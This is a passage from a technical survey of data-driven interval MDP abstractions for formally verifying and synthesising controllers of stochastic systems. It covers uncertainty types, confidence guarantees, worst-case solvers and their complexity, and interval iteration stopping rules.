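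Badings and coworkers developed this method for linear systems in 2022 and 2023. Instead of Clopper–Pearson intervals, they used the scenario approach, a theory of optimisation problems with one constraint for each random sample. It bounds the probability that a solution violates a new sample's constraint, using the number of existing samples whose constraints it violates. *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (2024) also combines known dynamics, noise samples and the scenario approach. Its method builds actions by working backwards from a target to the states that can reach it, and an action can lead to several possible probability distributions.

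The samples can also be used to bound the whole noise distribution at once. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which probability must move to turn one into the other. Gracia, Boskos and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances*, let the adversary choose any noise distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the empirical distribution of the samples. A single confidence statement, that the true distribution is within this distance, covers all the cells and actions, so the error probability does not have to be divided among the intervals.

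However, a small Wasserstein distance can still allow large changes in probability. Suppose the noise puts a probability of 0.5 per unit of length just inside the edge of a target cell. The strip within 0.2 of the edge then holds a probability of 0.1, at an average distance of 0.1 from the edge. Moving that probability just outside the cell takes a Wasserstein distance of only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so an adversary allowed that distance can lower the probability of hitting the target by 0.1. According to Nazeri and colleagues, later work extends the method to unknown dynamics but requires observations of the dynamics without noise.

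Noise partitioning is useful when the user knows the noise distribution but the noise acts in a complicated way, for example by multiplying the state. Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) present it in *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning*. The user divides the range of the noise into pieces of known probability and bounds the successors of a cell for each piece. The total probability of the pieces whose successors all land in s′ is a lower bound on the transition probability, and the total for the pieces with any successor in s′ is an upper bound. For the rule x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + w(k) and the cell [0, 1), dividing the noise range at −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 gives the interval [0.341, 0.819]. Counting with Lipschitz inflation approaches the same interval as the number of samples grows.

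### Sampling the dynamics and the noise separately

In January 2025, Nazeri and colleagues removed the need to know f when the noise is additive. Their method requires samples of f without noise, samples of the noise on its own, and a Lipschitz constant (or separate bounds on the derivatives).

The noise-free samples show which actions are possible. Suppose input u takes x to a point x′ that lies a distance r inside a target region. If the Lipschitz constant is L, the same input takes every state within r/L of x into the region. If such neighbourhoods cover a whole cell, the action is valid there. Otherwise, the method enlarges the target region, up to a set limit. This step involves no statistics, so its result is certain if L is correct.

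The method then computes the transition intervals from the noise samples. It shifts the target region by each noise value, then counts and computes Clopper–Pearson bounds as it would for inflated successors. Nazeri and colleagues compared the resulting guarantees with those from the scenario approach on the same three benchmarks. The table gives the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal safely from a fixed starting state.

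| Benchmark | Scenario, 1,000 noise samples | Clopper–Pearson, 1,000 | Scenario, 10,000 | Clopper–Pearson, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.203 | 0.343 | 0.732 | 0.761 |
| Oscillator | 0.149 | 0.225 | 0.437 | 0.471 |
| Car parking | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.490 | 0.572 |

The better intervals helped in every case, but ten times as many noise samples helped far more. Without enlarged target regions, the guarantee with 10,000 samples dropped to 0.224 for the car and to zero for the other two systems.

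Most of the data was used to learn the dynamics. The car benchmark used 49 starting states and 147 inputs for each, in each of 1,600 cells, which makes about 11.5 million noise-free samples. Only 10,000 noise samples were used for all 452,574 transitions of the model. Such a dataset is realistic for a simulator whose noise can be switched off, but hardly for a physical machine.

### The assumptions side by side

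| Method | What the user must know | What the user must sample | What the confidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, deterministic dynamics (Jackson and colleagues) | kernel, norm bound B, noise level R | noisy successors of known states | error of the fit, expressed in the interval ends |
| Gaussian process for part of the dynamics (Jiang and colleagues) | the rest of the dynamics, noise distribution, kernel, B | transitions | error of the fit |
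| Scenario bounds | linear dynamics | noise | the transition intervals |
| Wasserstein set | dynamics, limits on the size or tails of the noise | noise | distance from the samples to the true noise distribution |
| Noise partitioning | dynamics and noise distribution | nothing | no statistical error |
| Separate sampling (Nazeri and colleagues, January 2025) | Lipschitz constant or derivative bounds | noise-free dynamics, and noise | the transition intervals |
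| Counting (Nazeri and colleagues, August 2025) | Lipschitz constant | noisy transitions | the transition intervals |

Several of these methods also restrict the form of the noise. Zhang and Soudjani criticise Gaussian process methods for assuming additive noise that is either bounded or light-tailed. Their running example, a two-variable model of a bistable switch, may have Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. No finite R exists for such noise, so the error bound for the fit does not apply, and a few extreme measurements can distort the fit. Counting still works with Cauchy noise, because an extreme successor changes each count by at most one.

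## How aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are carried through

With any of these methods, the width of the intervals combines several kinds of uncertainty. More data reduces only some of them, so it matters which kind dominates.

### Chance, ignorance and position in the cell

Knowing that a coin is fair does not let us predict the next toss. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and more data cannot reduce it. A coin of unknown bias adds epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the probability itself. Ten thousand tosses would nearly remove it. Someone with no reason to favour either side would assign heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, so a single number cannot distinguish them. Intervals show the difference by assigning [0.5, 0.5] to the fair coin and, for example, [0.4, 0.6] to the other.

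*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same distinction with a drone. The paper describes the wind by a probability distribution, which weather records can supply. It describes the drone's mass by a set of possible values, because the mass is one fixed number and an engineer who knows only that it lies between 0.75 and 1.25 kg has no basis for calling some values more likely than others.

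Grouping states into cells adds discretisation uncertainty, which does not fit neatly into either the aleatoric or the epistemic category. In the example cell [0, 1), the probability of staying ranges from 0.477 to 0.683, depending on where in the cell the system is. This variation is not random in the way the noise is, because each position has one exact probability of staying. It does not come from missing knowledge of the system either, because it would remain if an engineer had all the equations, and a controller measures the position at every step. The range arises because the finite model does not record the position within the cell.

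### Where each kind enters the calculation

The lower bound that Jiang and colleagues use has a separate operation for each kind. Without the controller, for a system with a known part f, an unknown part g and noise w, it is

The lower bound on the probability of moving from s to s′, P_low(s, s′), is at most the smallest value of Pr(f(x) + g + w ∈ s′) over all x in s and all values of g within its error band.

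The noise stays inside as a probability. The two minimisations deal with the position in the cell and with ignorance of g.

Suppose the example system also has an unknown steady drift g between −0.1 and 0.1, so that x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + g + w(k). From the state 0.5, the probability of landing in [0, 1) is between 0.573 and 0.661, a range due entirely to the unknown drift. If the drift is zero and the position varies across [0, 1), the range is [0.477, 0.683]. If both vary, it is [0.407, 0.683].

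At every step, the worst-case recursion sums over the next cells to average over the noise, and takes the minimum over the allowed distributions to account for everything the intervals leave open, whatever the reason. The chance β of an unlucky dataset does not appear in the recursion. It affects the width of the intervals when the user computes them, and the final result as a whole then holds with probability at least 1 − β over the random draw of the dataset.

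Unlike methods that keep β outside the transition intervals, *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* uses the confidence in the fitted curve as the lower end of an interval, as if the fit could fail afresh at each step. With a lower end of 0.999 at every step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is only 0.37. But the error bound covers all states at once, so a fit that is good enough at the first step is good enough at every later step. Counting the 0.001 once, as part of β, would avoid this loss.

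### Reading the nested guarantee

The final result has the form "with confidence 1 − β over datasets, the satisfaction probability is at least λ", or

Pr over datasets [ Pr over runs (success) ≥ λ ] ≥ 1 − β.

The inner probability concerns the noise in future runs, and the outer one concerns the noise in the recorded transitions. λ varies between datasets because the user computes it from the data. In synthesis, the controller varies too. In the DARSY paper, Badings and colleagues explain the confidence in a single interval as a frequency: if one drew many datasets, at least a fraction 1 − β′ would give a correct interval.

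When λ = 0.9 and β = 0.01, a certificate computed from a given dataset is either right, in which case the system succeeds with probability at least 0.9, or wrong, in which case the guarantee puts no limit on how far below 0.9 the true probability lies. Multiplying λ by 1 − β gives 0.891, which is a valid lower bound only on the average success probability over many repetitions of the whole procedure, from collecting data to running the system, and only if every repetition certifies at least 0.9.

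The 1% applies to each dataset, not to each run. If 1,000 drones fly under identical conditions with a controller certified from one dataset, the certificate is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them. If 1,000 controllers are each certified from their own dataset, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most ten.

The 99% describes the procedure before the data arrive. Probably the most natural misreading is that, given the dataset in hand, there is a 99% chance that the true probability is at least 0.9. Suppose an engineer tries to certify 500 designs, all with a true success probability below 0.9. On average, up to five of them may still receive a certificate of 0.9 or more, and every one of those certificates is wrong. To calculate the probability that a particular certificate is correct, the engineer would also need to know how common good designs are.

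λ is also not an estimate of how often the system succeeds. In DARSY's one-dimensional temperature benchmark, the interval model gave a safety guarantee of 0.548 from 100,000 samples per cell and input, but 99.3% of simulated runs were safe.

A smaller β widens the intervals and so can lower λ slightly, but it does not make the system any safer. In the example cell, reducing the error probability from one in a million to one in a trillion widens the learned interval by about 0.02. Users can therefore choose a very small β, and an unlucky dataset is seldom the most serious concern.

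### Which source dominates, and what reduces it

The learned interval for the example cell, [0.318, 0.837], is about 0.52 wide. True variation across the cell accounts for 0.21 of this width. Another 0.27 comes from the counting method, which has to cover all the states in the cell under the same noise value, and the finite sample adds only 0.04. Collecting more data would therefore narrow the interval only slightly, as the following variations show. Each uses an error probability of 10⁻⁶ per interval and samples that start from the centre of the cell or, if the cell is split, from the centre of each piece.

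| Change to the example | Learned interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None (10,000 samples, Lipschitz constant 0.5) | 0.32 to 0.84 | 0.52 |
| A million samples | 0.34 to 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Starting cell in 4 pieces, 2,500 samples each | 0.41 to 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Starting cell in 100 pieces, 100 samples each | 0.25 to 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Lipschitz constant overstated as 1 | 0 to 0.94 | 0.94 |

When the cell is split into four pieces, its interval runs from the lowest of the four lower bounds to the highest of the four upper bounds. This split narrows the interval more than collecting a hundred times as much data would. But with 100 pieces, each piece has so few samples that the interval is wider than at the start, and random variation among the pieces would usually widen it further. The overstated Lipschitz constant widens the interval the most, and collecting more transitions would not correct this.

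The car-parking experiment by Nazeri and colleagues shows a similar pattern. They had 200 million transitions, or about 11,500 for each cell and input, yet the guarantee was vacuous without subdivision. Dividing each cell into nine pieces gave useful guarantees, although each piece had only about 1,300 transitions per input. Part of the improvement came from the controller, which could then use a different input in each piece.

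Sampling error can still dominate when a task takes many steps, because small margins accumulate. In DARSY's mountain-car benchmark, where a car has to reach the top of a hill, the guarantee rose with the same cells from 0.055 with 1,000 samples per cell and input to 0.770 with 10,000 and 0.974 with 100,000.

Shrinking all the cells is less dependable than subdividing only the starting cells. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, point out that finer partitions can make the bounds worse. The example explains part of the difficulty. If every cell has a small width d, the successors of one cell under one noise value fill a stretch of width d/2. If the system enters a target cell with probability q, this stretch lies inside the target with probability about q/2 and touches it with probability about 3q/2. Even with unlimited data, the learned interval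 is therefore roughly [q/2, 3q/2], however small d is. An adversary can use the lower ends for cells above the expected next state and the upper ends for cells below it, which reduces the probability of landing above the expected state from 0.5 to 0.25.

If each starting cell is split into ten pieces and the targets stay the same, the interval becomes about [0.95q, 1.05q], and the adversary can lower the same probability only to 0.475. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for known dynamics and a bounded horizon, the bounds converge to the best achievable probability if the sets of allowed distributions shrink towards single distributions as the cells get smaller. Interval models built from sets of successors do not guarantee this.

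### What merging the sources costs

A finished interval does not show how much of its width comes from the unknown law and how much from the position in the cell. The position changes from one visit to the next, whereas a steady drift of −0.1 is the same at every step and in every cell. But the interval model allows the adversary to change both at any step.

Suppose a robot crosses a narrow bridge in a steady crosswind of unknown direction. At each step it falls off with probability 0.1 + d if it is in the right half of the bridge and 0.1 − d if it is in the left half, where d is fixed and lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The robot is equally likely to start in either half, and after each step it survives, it is again equally likely to be in either half. Whatever the value of d, the average chance of falling is 0.1 per step, so the robot survives ten steps with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

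An interval model discards the dependence between the two halves, as it did with the drone's eastward and westward legs, and records an interval of [0.05, 0.15] for the probability of falling in each. Its adversary chooses 0.15 in both, and the guaranteed probability drops to 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20. Knowing d more precisely would narrow the gap, although not knowing it had no effect on the true answer in this example.

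The standard reply is that the adversary's extra freedom keeps the lower bound valid and lets the computation treat one state at a time. Badings and Abate acknowledge the drawback that, in their vehicle model, the adversary may pick new steering and drag coefficients at every step. Fixing the coefficients would make the model partially observable, since they would become part of a state that the controller cannot fully measure. The best input could then depend on everything the controller had observed so far, which would make it drastically harder to find.

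Sometimes designers add such freedom on purpose. Badings, Romao and coworkers applied their method to a building with ten state variables, the temperatures of its five rooms and five radiators. Partitioning a ten-dimensional state space was infeasible, so they replaced the heat flow between rooms with a disturbance that could take any value within fixed limits. This let them treat each room separately, but it discarded information. The real heat flow depends on the neighbouring temperatures and cannot vary so freely.

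### Parameter sets and posterior distributions

An engineer who knows the form of the equations can keep the unknown parameters separate from the noise for longer. In the drone problem, Badings and colleagues ask for a controller whose success probability is at least λ for every mass in the range. A thrust of 5 newtons for one second accelerates a drone from rest to 4 m/s if its mass is 1.25 kg and to 6.7 m/s if it is 0.75 kg. The method computes a set of successors that covers every possible mass, shifts the set by each recorded noise value, and then counts as it would with inflated successors. It doesn't require a known noise distribution or a probability distribution over the masses.

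They compared this with a controller designed as if the mass were exactly 1 kg. When the true mass was at either end of the range, the simulated success probability fell below the guaranteed probability for 6% of the starting states. With the parameter set included, this never happened, even for masses well outside the range. The noise in this test was almost zero, so the failures came from ignoring the uncertainty about the mass.

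Once the intervals are built, the two kinds of uncertainty are no longer separate, and the adversary can in effect change the mass at every step. The wider sets also make the model larger. In the vehicle experiment by Badings and Abate, uncertain coefficients raised the number of transitions from 205 million to 354 million and the time to build the abstraction from about 9 to 16 minutes.

For a fixed controller, one can limit the adversary by dividing the parameter range, computing a guarantee for each part and keeping the lowest. The result is valid because the true parameter lies in one of the parts. With ten equal parts for d, the guarantee in the bridge example rises from 0.20 to 0.33, close to the true 0.35. The number of abstractions grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so three parameters with ten parts each require 1,000. This approach also requires equations with parameters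 in them, unlike the counting method.

A Bayesian analysis replaces the set of possible values with a probability distribution. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value is before the data are seen, and updates it to a posterior. If the delivery robot gets near its dock in 800 of 1,000 moves and the prior is uniform, the posterior puts 99% of its probability between about 0.766 and 0.831. The Clopper–Pearson interval is almost the same, 0.765 to 0.832, but its confidence level has a different meaning. Given these data and this prior, the true value lies in the Bayesian interval with probability 0.99, which is how people often misinterpret a confidence level.

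A posterior over whole models also preserves the dependencies between states. For the bridge, one can repeatedly draw a value of d and compute the survival probability for that value. Every draw gives 0.35, so uncertainty about the wind correctly has no effect on the answer. As earlier work on systems with partly unknown dynamics, Badings and colleagues mention a 2017 Bayesian verification method by Haesaert and coworkers, which is for dynamics without noise.

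A Bayesian result depends on the prior, which may be hard to justify for a nonlinear system with unknown equations. Averaging over the posterior can also hide a bad case. If a drone survives each of ten gusts with probability either 0.9 or 1, and both values are equally plausible, its average chance of surviving all ten is 0.67. A guarantee that has to hold for both values can be no higher than 0.35. Reporting the posterior probability that the success probability exceeds a threshold λ, instead of the average, keeps aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separate. But estimating that posterior probability from a finite number of sampled models introduces sampling error.

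## Finding the worst case in one state, and its cost

Whichever method supplies the intervals, a solver computes worst-case probabilities by repeatedly replacing each state's value with the lowest average of its successors' values that the intervals allow. Finding this average is a small optimisation problem. A model with 40,000 states, three actions and a deadline of 200 steps requires solving 24 million of these problems, so the time each one takes matters.

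### Greedy allocation

Fix a state and, if the model has actions, an action. Number the possible successors from 1 to n, and let successor i have the current value V_i and the interval [l_i, u_i]. The adversary chooses probabilities γ_i to

minimise Σ γ_i · V_i

subject to l_i ≤ γ_i ≤ u_i for every i, and Σ γ_i = 1.

The objective and the constraints are linear, so any linear programming solver could handle this problem. But the constraints are so simple that sorting the states is enough. This method, called greedy allocation or O-maximisation (O is the ordering of the states), has three steps.

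1. Give every successor its lower bound. This leaves a remainder R = 1 − Σ l_i.
2. Sort the successors by value, lowest first.
3. Go down the list and raise each probability to its upper bound until R runs out. The successor at which that happens gets whatever is left, and all later ones keep their lower bounds.

Suppose a state has three successors: the goal, a failure state, and a middle state from which the worst-case probability of success is 0.6.

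| Successor | Value | Interval | Worst distribution | Best distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Goal | 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average value | | | 0.68 | 0.89 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.65, so R is 0.35. The failure state gets 0.15 of it, which raises its probability to the upper bound. The middle state gets the other 0.2, and the goal stays at its lower bound of 0.5. The best case uses the same procedure but starts with the highest-value state.

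An exchange argument shows that no allowed distribution has a lower average than the greedy one. Suppose an allowed distribution differs from the greedy one, and let i be the first successor in the sorted list where they differ. Greedy allocation gives i as much probability as it can, so the other distribution gives i less and some later successor j more. Moving probability from j to i until one of them matches its greedy value keeps both within their bounds, and it cannot raise the average because V_i is at most V_j. At most n − 1 such moves turn the distribution into the greedy one. For example, putting 0.15 on failure, 0.25 on the middle state and 0.6 on the goal gives an average of 0.75. Moving 0.05 from the goal to failure lowers this to 0.70, and moving another 0.05 from the goal to the middle state lowers it to 0.68.

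*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) proves the same result with running totals. The total probability of the first k successors in the list is at most the sum of their upper bounds, and also at most 1 minus the sum of the other successors' lower bounds. Greedy allocation reaches the smaller of these limits for every k at once. The worst distribution therefore depends on the values only through their order. Changing the middle state's value from 0.6 to 0.1 or 0.9 would change the average but not the distribution.

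There is also a way to check a worst case without sorting anything. For any number t,

lowest average ≥ t + Σ l_i · max(V_i − t, 0) − Σ u_i · max(t − V_i, 0).

The average equals t + Σ γ_i · (V_i − t), and the right-hand side uses the smallest allowed probability for each positive term and the largest for each negative one. With t = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.4 − 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.68. The two sides are equal whenever t is the value of the successor at which R runs out.

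### What one sweep costs

Sorting n successors takes about n log n comparisons, and the allocation then takes n steps. A general method for linear programmes is far slower. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_{\infty}$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) quotes a running time of order n^3.5 · L for it, where L is the number of bits in the input. For 400 successors, n log₂ n is about 3,500, while n^3.5 is over a billion.

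A sweep updates every state once. If each of 400 cells can lead to all 400, sorting separately for each cell takes about 1.4 million comparisons per sweep, and a deadline of h steps requires h sweeps. The solver cannot keep the first ordering because the values change between sweeps. For the waiting robot, for example, whether the shortcut or the detour is worse depends on how many steps remain. Lahijanian and colleagues therefore update the worst distributions in every iteration.

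However, all the states in a sweep can share one sort, because their successor values come from the same list even though their intervals differ. Zhong and Ye sort all the states once by value and then need only a number of steps proportional to the number of states for each state and action. In the example with 400 cells, this replaces 1.4 million comparisons with about 3,500, plus 160,000 steps of allocation. The states can't share a sort if the solver overwrites values during the sweep so that later states can use the new ones. The worst-case and best-case calculations also need separate sorts, since their values differ.

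In a sparse model, each state has few possible successors, so going through the full list of states for each one would be mostly wasted work. The solver can instead go through the list once, in order of value, and append each state to its predecessors' successor lists. This produces every successor list in sorted order, in time proportional to the number of transitions.

The solver can avoid sorting, because it only has to find the successor at which R runs out. It picks a successor at random, adds up the gaps u_i − l_i of all successors with lower values, and compares the total with R to decide which part of the list to discard. It then repeats this on the rest, as in a search for a median, and the expected number of steps is proportional to n. For lists of a few hundred successors, this is probably only modestly faster than a good sorting routine.

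Sparsity matters even more for memory. The largest benchmark model in *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) has 42,634 states, three actions and 48 million transitions. Each state-action pair therefore has about 376 possible successors on average, less than 1% of the states. Storing two bounds for every combination of state, action and successor, including the impossible ones, would take about 87 GB in double precision. With sparse storage, the whole computation needed 4.88 GB.

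Learned abstractions are sparse only if the method can rule out transitions. A Clopper–Pearson upper bound is above zero even when no sample reached the target cell, so a solver that uses these bounds as given has to store a transition for every pair of cells.

### Parallel hardware

Each state's update uses only the values from the previous sweep, so a computer can update many states at once. IntervalMDP.jl, a package for the Julia programming language, also splits up the work within a single state when it runs on a graphics processor (GPU). It sorts the state's successors by comparing many pairs at once, which takes 45 rounds for 512 successors.

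The allocation looks harder to split, since each successor takes its share from what the earlier ones left. But that share depends on the earlier successors only through the sum of their gaps:

share of i = the smaller of u_i − l_i and max(R − the sum of the earlier gaps, 0).

In the example with three successors, the earlier gaps add up to 0 for failure, 0.15 for the middle state and 0.45 for the goal, so the shares are 0.15, 0.2 and 0. A GPU can compute all these sums in about log₂ n rounds by adding in pairs, then compute all the shares at once.

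Mathiesen and colleagues compared their package with PRISM, a widely used model checker for probabilistic systems, and with bmdp-tool, an earlier program for interval models. They used 35 models, a deadline of 200 steps, and a desktop computer with a four-core processor and a modest GPU. The times for the largest model, without loading the file, were:

| Solver | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| bmdp-tool | 6,865 |
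| PRISM | 1,235 |
| IntervalMDP.jl on the main processor | 372 |
| IntervalMDP.jl on the GPU | 30 |

The GPU thus completed a sweep through 48 million transitions in about 0.15 seconds. The paper's conclusion gives a speed-up of 50 to 200 times over earlier tools, but on this model the GPU was 41 times as fast as PRISM. For models with fewer than roughly 25,000 transitions, the GPU's overhead outweighs the gain. The improvement comes from memory layout as well as parallelism. IntervalMDP.jl stores transitions one after another, which uses the processor's cache better than the dictionary lookups in the older tools.

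DARSY, the tool for learned abstractions, also uses the Python library JAX to process many states at once. Badings and colleagues list IMPaCT, a 2024 tool by Wooding and Lavaei for interval models, among the tools that need an explicit model of the dynamics.

A faster solver barely reduces the total running time if building the abstraction takes much longer than solving it, as in the Gaussian process experiments by Jackson and colleagues.

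### How hard the whole problem is

Greedy allocation makes each sweep fast, but a reachability problem without a deadline has no fixed number of sweeps. For an interval Markov chain without actions, a single linear programme can solve for all the states without any sweeps. Its unknowns are the worst-case probabilities p(s), and it maximises their sum, subject to the condition that each p(s) is at most the lowest average of its successors' values. The value is 1 at the goal and 0 at states from which the adversary can avoid the goal for ever.

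The condition covers infinitely many distributions, but the inequality with t reduces it to a short list of linear constraints. p(s) satisfies the condition exactly when some number t makes the right-hand side at least p(s), and a few extra variables express the maxima in linear form. The size of the programme therefore grows in proportion to the number of transitions, and standard methods solve it in polynomial time.

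According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026), Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska established this polynomial bound for interval chains in 2013. In the same year, Puggelli and coworkers constructed linear programmes for the optimistic case with actions, in which the controller and the adversary are both chosen to favour success. Suilen and Pérez prove that the worst case of any fixed controller can be computed in polynomial time when arbitrary linear inequalities define the sets of possible transition probabilities. Their result is for discounted rewards, which shrink by a constant factor with each step of delay.

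Choosing the controller is harder because the value of a state is now the highest of several minima, one for each action. Zhong and Ye explain why the usual linear programme fails. If p(s) must be at least every action's minimum, the worst distributions and the values are both variables, and the constraints multiply one by the other. If p(s) must be at most some action's minimum, each combination of actions has its own region of solutions, and the union of these regions need not be convex.

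A proposed controller is still easy to check, so Suilen and Pérez conclude that deciding whether some controller guarantees at least a given value is in NP. They also show that this problem is at least as hard as solving parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs. In October 2026, Zhong and Ye still described finding a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games as a longstanding open problem.

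The hardness result applies to interval models because the proof needs only actions whose successors the adversary can choose freely, and giving each successor the interval [0, 1] allows this. The result also holds for reachability. Discounting by a factor c has the same effect as stopping with probability 1 − c at every step. Once the rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each can serve as the probability that a run stopping at that step ends at the goal rather than at a dead end.

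### Policy iteration

The hardness proof relies on discount factors that can be arbitrarily close to 1. For a fixed discount factor, papers from 2026 report much more favorable results for policy iteration. This method starts with any choice of actions, computes its worst case exactly, switches to the actions that look best given the resulting values, and repeats until nothing changes. A similar iteration can compute the worst case itself by fixing a distribution for each state, solving the resulting ordinary Markov chain, replacing each distribution with the one given by greedy allocation, and repeating.

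Each round improves the values, but the number of rounds was hard to bound because a set of distributions can have exponentially many corners. Asadi and colleagues point out that a 2021 paper claimed a polynomial bound by using a known reduction to games. That reduction creates one action for every corner, so the game can be exponentially larger than the original model.

In January 2026, Asadi and colleagues proved the first strongly polynomial bound, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends on the numbers of states and actions but not on how many digits the probabilities have. Their proof covers sets in which no probability may differ from an estimate by more than a fixed amount, the same for all successors of a state and action. In May, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, improved the bound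 and extended it to sets that limit the total probability moved. Neither paper covers most learned intervals, whose widths vary with the counts. Zhong and Ye closed this gap in October with a bound for arbitrary intervals. For S states and A pairs of a state and an action, policy iteration takes a number of operations of order

(A − S + 1) · (S⁴ + A·S).

The proof uses the fact that the worst case depends only on the order of the states' values. A round can leave an error only if the current values put some states in the wrong order, and the error is at most a constant times the largest difference between the true values of two such states. This difference at least halves after a fixed number of rounds. The pairwise differences among S numbers fall into at most 2S − 3 ranges between successive powers of two, so the difference can halve at most 2S − 3 times before no states are in the wrong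 order.

In practice, the number of rounds is far below this worst-case bound. With a discount factor of 0.5, Asadi and colleagues' experiments took at most a few dozen rounds on four standard benchmarks with up to 256 states. On a fifth benchmark, which they designed to be slow, the number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of states.

None of these bounds covers reachability without a deadline, where the discount factor is exactly 1. The formula above omits a factor that depends on the discount and appears twice in the full bound. This factor is 3 for a discount of 0.5 and 528 for 0.99, and it grows without limit as the discount approaches 1. Solvers for learned abstractions mostly use repeated sweeps, whose convergence and stopping rules are a separate matter.

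### Other sets of distributions

The worst-case distribution within intervals is quick to compute because it depends only on how the successors rank by value. The same is true for sets that limit the total probability moved, where the adversary takes probability from the highest-valued successors and gives all of it to the lowest-valued one.

Wasserstein sets don't have this property, because moving probability further uses up more of the allowed distance. Suppose failure, the middle state and the goal lie in a row, one unit apart, with values 0, 0.6 and 1 and estimated probabilities 0.1, 0.25 and 0.65. The adversary may move probability by a total of 0.1 (amount times distance). Moving it from the middle state to failure lowers the average value by 0.6 per unit of distance, compared with 0.5 from the goal to failure and 0.4 from the goal to the middle state. The adversary therefore moves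 0.1 from the middle state to failure, and the average falls from 0.80 to 0.74. If the middle state's value were 0.4, the order of the values would be the same, but the most damaging move would be from the goal to the middle state.

One can solve this inner problem by setting a penalty per unit of distance, moving each piece of probability to wherever the value plus the penalty is lowest, and adjusting the penalty until the total movement fits the limit. Zhong and Ye give the following computational complexities, up to constant factors.

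| Set of distributions | Work per sweep that all states share | Further work per state and action | Policy iteration, fixed discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | S log S | S | (A − S + 1)(S⁴ + A·S) |
| Limit on total probability moved | S log S | S | (A − S + 1)(S⁴ + A·S) |
| Wasserstein | S² log S | S log S | (A − S + 1)(S⁷ + A·S log S) |

Other distances can make the exact worst case hard to work with. If the set limits the Euclidean distance from the estimate, the worst case involves square roots. Asadi and colleagues prove that comparing it with a threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, a problem not known to be in NP.

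Adding constraints to intervals can also rule out the sorting method. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) tighten an abstraction by bounding the probability of overlapping groups of successors, which requires solving a linear programme for each update. They avoid this with a model that assigns fixed probabilities to sets of cells and lets the adversary choose a cell within each set. The worst case is then the average of the lowest value in each set, weighted by the sets' probabilities.

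## Interval iteration: reachability bounds from below and above

For a task without a deadline, the solver needs a rule for when to stop sweeping, and the most common rule can leave the result far from the true value. Interval iteration fixes this by computing two sequences of values, one below the true value and one above, and stopping when they are close.

### Robust value iteration

The sequence from below starts with V₀ equal to 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Goal and unsafe states keep their values, and each sweep updates every other state s by

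V_{k+1}(s) = max over actions a of [ min over γ in Δ(s, a) of Σ γ(s′) · V_k(s′) ],

where Δ(s, a) is the set of distributions that the intervals allow for action a. Greedy allocation finds the minimum.

V_k(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal from s within k steps that a controller can guarantee. As in an interval Markov chain, these values rise towards a limit V* as k grows, so a controller can guarantee a probability arbitrarily close to V*.

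No controller can guarantee more than V*. Suppose the adversary always picks the distribution with the lowest average of V*. Then the expected value of V* at the current state never rises from one step to the next, whatever the controller does. This expected value starts at V*(s) and is always at least the probability of having already reached the goal, because V* is 1 there, so that probability never exceeds V*(s). Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove convergence more generally, for total rewards and for any polytope of distributions.

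A controller that picks any action with the highest value may never reach the target. Suppose a robot can either wait or jump, and a jump ends at the dock or in a fall with probability 0.5 each. After the first sweep, jumping has value 0.5 and waiting has value 0, but from the second sweep on both have value 0.5. A controller that breaks the tie by waiting at every step never docks. The solver can avoid this by replacing an action only when another is strictly better. It can also store one action per sweep and use them in reverse order, which gives a time-dependent strategy like those Mathiesen and colleagues compute.

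### Stopping when the changes are small

Many solvers stop once no value has changed by more than some tolerance in the last sweep. For example, a state might stay where it is with probability 0.999 and move to the goal or to failure with probability 0.0005 each. By symmetry, its true value is 0.5. The first sweep raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0005, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.001 stops and returns 0.0005.

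In this example, the remaining error is always 999 times the last change. A tolerance of one in a million would leave an error of about 0.001, and even that tolerance would fail for a state that stays with probability 0.999999. Some solvers divide the change by the current value. This relative test helps, but with the same tolerance of 0.001 it still stops after 694 sweeps at 0.25, half the true value. States like this are common in abstractions of slow systems that are sampled often, because such a system rarely leaves its cell in one time step.

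Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, demonstrated the flaw in the model checker PRISM. Their chain has 21 states in a row, and the system starts in the middle. Any step back towards the middle returns it to the start, so it reaches an end only by moving the same way ten times running. The probability of ending at the left is 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.001, PRISM returned 0.00098 after ten sweeps, and 0.198 after 780 sweeps with the relative test. In both cases it reported that the iteration had converged.

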